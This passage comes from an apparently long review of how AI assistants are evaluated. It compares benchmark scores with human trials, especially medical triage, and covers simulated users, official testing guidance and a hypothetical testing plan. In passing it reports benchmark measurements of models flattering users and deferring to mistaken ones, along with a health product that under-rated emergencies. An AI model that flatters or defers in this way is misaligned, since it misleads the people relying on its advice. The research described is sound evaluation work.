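The gap was much larger in the medical trial described at the start, where people using the models scored at least 60 points lower than the models alone at naming relevant conditions. About 26 points of that loss came before the model had named a relevant condition, often because people left out symptoms. Roughly 34 points or more were lost after the model had named one. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the loss in ChatBench, but probably less than half of the loss in the medical trial.

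Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary medical benchmark would have predicted how users performed. They selected 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA that mentioned the conditions in their ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared the exam scores of three models with the scores of each model's users. The model's exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

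These gaps are large enough to be convincing, but the lack of correlation is less convincing. Only six exam questions were about tinnitus and ten about a bleed around the brain, so a single lucky answer could move a model's tinnitus score by 17 points. That much noise would hide any moderate correlation.

A developer choosing among the three models would have faced a further difficulty, because each way of testing them put a different model first.

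| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's own answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The differences in the second row could be due to chance. Still, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition at least about as often as the other models, yet its users wrote down the fewest relevant conditions. Even a benchmark that used whole conversations could have missed this if it scored only the model's messages.

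### Model, software and context

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a general reason for expecting such mismatches. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the surrounding software (its instructions, memory, search tools and interface) and C is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other has added instructions to ask about allergies and current medicines first. A test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score, although their patients will receive different advice.

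The argument proves that a score for M doesn't determine B, but researchers still have to measure how much B changes with S and C in each case. The argument also applies to human trials, since a trial uses one version of the software and one group of people, and its result may not hold after a redesign or in another country. If researchers required certainty, the argument would rule out every test except observing the finished product in use.

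If an assistant tells someone with stroke symptoms to wait until Monday, a benchmark needs only one fixed prompt to show that it can make this mistake. Testers can also run fixed prompts through the finished product instead of the bare model, which covers S as well as M, or compare two versions of a model with everything else unchanged. A low benchmark score usually means poor results for users too, although ChatBench shows that people can sometimes get better results from a model than a benchmark does.

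In the paper's audit, two trained coders scored each of the 16 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight properties, such as whether it tests the model's ability to clarify a vague request. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). As mentioned at the start, no benchmark scored above zero on helping the user check a reply, and 15 of the 16 scored zero on whether the user can steer how the model reaches its answer. Even WildBench, which draws on logs of over a million real chats, scores only single replies. The audit covered well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample, so others may test these properties.

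A benchmark could measure how well a model helps users check its answers, and the paper comes close to providing one. Its coders scored how well three models supported checking in 180 transcripts, under four sets of instructions. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 to help the user check its answer raised its score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same instructions left GPT-4o at 0.33, so a company can't assume that what works with one model will work with another.

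But nobody measured whether users caught more errors with the higher-scoring replies. The experiments with reasoning summaries described earlier give some reason to doubt that they would, because people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but did not answer better. A human trial would have to show that higher-scoring replies help users catch errors before the score could be the kind of inexpensive stand-in that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed.

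### What benchmarks do better

Benchmarks can track models as they change. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats. Each model's replies went through 3,147 checks for flattery, deference to mistaken users, claims to have human experiences and similar faults. No series of human trials could have compared so many models on identical material. The failure rate of xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, while the rate for three Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026 (30.8% to 28.6%).

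The researchers selected messages likely to provoke these faults, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't measure how much each fault matters to users. In the experiments on political attitudes described earlier, validation made people enjoy a chatbot more, but one-sided facts were what changed their views. A developer could therefore greatly improve a flattery score without making users' beliefs any more accurate.

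Benchmarks can also produce results faster than human trials. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024 but appeared in a journal only in February 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a doctor, on 7 January 2026. By August, *CARE-Bench* (2026) already cited an outside test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which had used cases written by clinicians. The product had rated some emergencies as less urgent than they were and had recommended seeing a doctor in some cases where the person could have stayed at home. Because the test involved no patients, it can't measure how many would have followed the advice, but it gave OpenAI specific errors to fix.

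Benchmarks are also better at finding rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A trial with 1,800 chatbot conversations, as in the medical study, would have about a one-in-six chance of including at least one such failure. An automated test with 30,000 conversations would have a 95% chance, provided its prompts resembled real ones. If the product handled a million conversations a day, it would fail this way about 100 times daily. Some failures are also too dangerous to study with real users, such as encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

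Fixed prompts don't guarantee a stable score, however. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests, and scored the replies to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring methods. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method counted 97% of replies as unsafe, while another counted about 12%. Across 13 models, the safest and least safe stayed near the ends of the ranking with every combination of prompts and scoring method, but one model in the middle moved by nine places. Benchmarks like these can identify a very unsafe model but shouldn't be used to choose between two similar ones.

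Vaccaro and colleagues propose combining the speed of benchmarks with the evidence from human trials. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift varies with benchmark scores, then forecast each new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run new trials as spot checks, or when the forecast passed a danger threshold. But each model tested with people supplies only one data point. With six models and five benchmarks, an equation could fit the past results almost perfectly by accident and still fail on the seventh model. ChatBench's weak correlations are also discouraging. Such forecasts could help researchers decide which models to test with people first, but they don't yet justify skipping those tests.

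### Simulated users

Simulated users could provide conversations without the cost of recruiting people. Chang and colleagues used their own data to train GPT-4o to simulate a user. For each question, it was trained to predict a real participant's first message, their next message after each reply, and their final answer. A conversation with three user messages supplied four training examples. They trained the simulator on 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on a question correlated with that of real users.

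| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse guide than the plain benchmark, because it didn't make the mistakes people make and got far too many questions right. Training helped a lot, but with Llama the simulated user ended up only 0.04 better than the benchmark. The training data included conversations with both assistants, so this experiment doesn't show whether the simulator would work for a new assistant, which is usually what a tester wants to evaluate.

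In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues replaced each participant with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real users of GPT-4o were about three points more accurate in choosing the level of care for every ten-point rise in the simulated score. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores had no detectable relationship for any of the models.

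The largest comparison comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work with the same assistant on the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas real people would object. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

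Zhou and colleagues summarised the differences by averaging six measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. But the index gives writing style as much weight as task success. The assistant's success rate differed by about 10 points on average between the closest simulator and people, and by about eight between two groups of people. Some simulators may therefore be good enough to estimate how often an assistant completes a booking, even though they don't write like customers.

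Other evidence points to the same flaws in simulators. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real messages with a language model's reconstructions of them, and found the largest difference in how people pace the information they give. This matters in medicine, where a user may never tell the assistant about the most important symptom. According to a survey of this research, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), more realistic simulators substantially lower assistants' scores, and simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects better than others. However, *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and writing documents.

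Using several simulators may reduce the problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users and had real people compare the assistants. An assistant's results with simulators it hadn't trained with reflected how well it did with people. However, these people said only which assistant they preferred.

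The cost advantage depends on the simulator. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces a small model, UserLM-2.0, that produces 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A valid conversation covers the task and sounds natural, and only 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations do both. GPT-5.6-Sol's valid conversations, at about $2 each, cost roughly as much as conversations with real people. The medical trial paid people £2.25 each for up to two scenarios, or about £2,900 in total. Most of the expense of such a trial probably comes from the researchers' time and the months of delay.

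Simulated users are most useful for testing how an assistant handles vague or incomplete messages. They are much less useful for testing whether a person will believe a wrong answer, because the model playing the user may be able to answer the question correctly. Good results with simulated users in customer service don't show that they work for this second purpose, since a customer making a booking seldom has to judge whether the assistant's claims are true.

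### What official bodies ask for

Official bodies recognise human studies but don't generally require them. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the code must evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify, for example through benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) or human uplift studies. A company could therefore use methods other than human studies. The evaluations also concern large-scale dangers, so they probably wouldn't cover ordinary bad advice to a user.

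In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone furthest in including people in its tests. Its *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing: confirming what a model can do, red teaming, and field testing under regular use. According to NIST, field testing is meant to show how often and for whom an interaction does good or harm. NIST's (2025) pilot report combined experts' judgements with testers' own perceptions. Like other user ratings, these perceptions can't replace a comparison with unassisted people. ARIA is a research programme, and companies don't have to take part.

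Most of the detailed official guidance covers automated tests. The draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until March 2026, gives voluntary guidance on benchmarks. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers only automated evaluations and lists scale and consistency as their strengths. The UK AI Security Institute, a member of this network, is a research body, not a regulator, so it can't require companies to run human studies. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the institute and its US counterpart could review plans for such studies in advance and keep sensitive details secure.

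### A testing plan for one assistant

Suppose a company wants to release a health assistant that tells people how urgently they need care. All the numbers below are hypothetical.

The company starts with 200 written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right level of care. It tests the finished product, including its software, on several versions of each case. One contains every fact, another omits an important symptom, and a third adds the user's mistaken guess, such as "it's probably just a migraine". It runs each version 20 times because the same model can give different advice each time. If the assistant tells people with stroke symptoms to stay at home, the company should fix this before going further, and a good average in a later trial wouldn't make the failure acceptable. A perfect score on the written cases wouldn't outweigh a trial in which users did badly.

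Next, several simulated users, at least one of them trained on real conversations, work through the 200 cases. The company instructs them to hold back some facts and to object when a reply seems wrong. In 40 cases, the advice depends heavily on how the user describes the problem. This could disprove the belief that an assistant that answers complete descriptions well will also give good answers in a real conversation. The other 160 cases may still be unsafe, because simulated users are too cooperative. The human trial should therefore include 20 of the 40 flagged cases and 20 chosen at random from the rest. If people also do badly on the randomly chosen cases, the simulated users missed a problem, and the company needs another way to select cases.

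The researchers randomly assign people to use either the assistant or whatever they would normally use at home. Each person gets two flagged cases and two others, and records a decision and how confident they are in it. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a ten-point difference when accuracy is around 50% requires 400 independent judgements per group. With two flagged cases per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the company needs 440 judgements on flagged cases in each group, or 220 people per group. The researchers also record whether the assistant's advice was right in each conversation, so that they can tell bad advice from good advice that people ignored.

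Suppose the assistant lowers accuracy by ten points on flagged cases and raises it by five on the others. A simple average over the trial gives a loss of 2.5 points. But flagged cases made up half of the trial and only a fifth of the original 200, so the company has to weight the results:

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = +2

A trial of this size couldn't distinguish a two-point gain from no effect, but it could detect the ten-point loss. Finding that loss would overturn the company's belief that an assistant with high benchmark scores helps its users on those cases. If those cases include emergencies, better decisions about colds don't make up for the loss. The trial could instead have shown that people easily notice an error that had looked alarming in the benchmark. It would still provide little evidence about rare failures or about people who have used the assistant for a year.

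After release, the company can learn from its logs which cases people bring. By these estimates, the assistant does harm overall if flagged cases make up more than a third of real conversations. If they make up 40%, the estimated effect changes from a two-point gain to a one-point loss, even though the assistant is the same.

Logs can cover large numbers of people. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom-checking website, where people could choose between a questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. But people who choose to chat may differ from those who prefer a questionnaire. The site also recorded only what care people said they would seek, not what they did.

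The company would have to follow some of its users to learn what happens to them. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues argue in *Symptom checkers* (2026) that written cases aren't sufficient, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use. Someone who is in pain and frightened may describe symptoms quite differently from a paid participant reading about them. Such a study could overturn the findings of even a well-run trial with written cases, but it would also take the longest. The company should therefore rerun the benchmark after every update to the model or its software, and repeat the trial on the flagged cases if the scores change by more than an amount set in advance.
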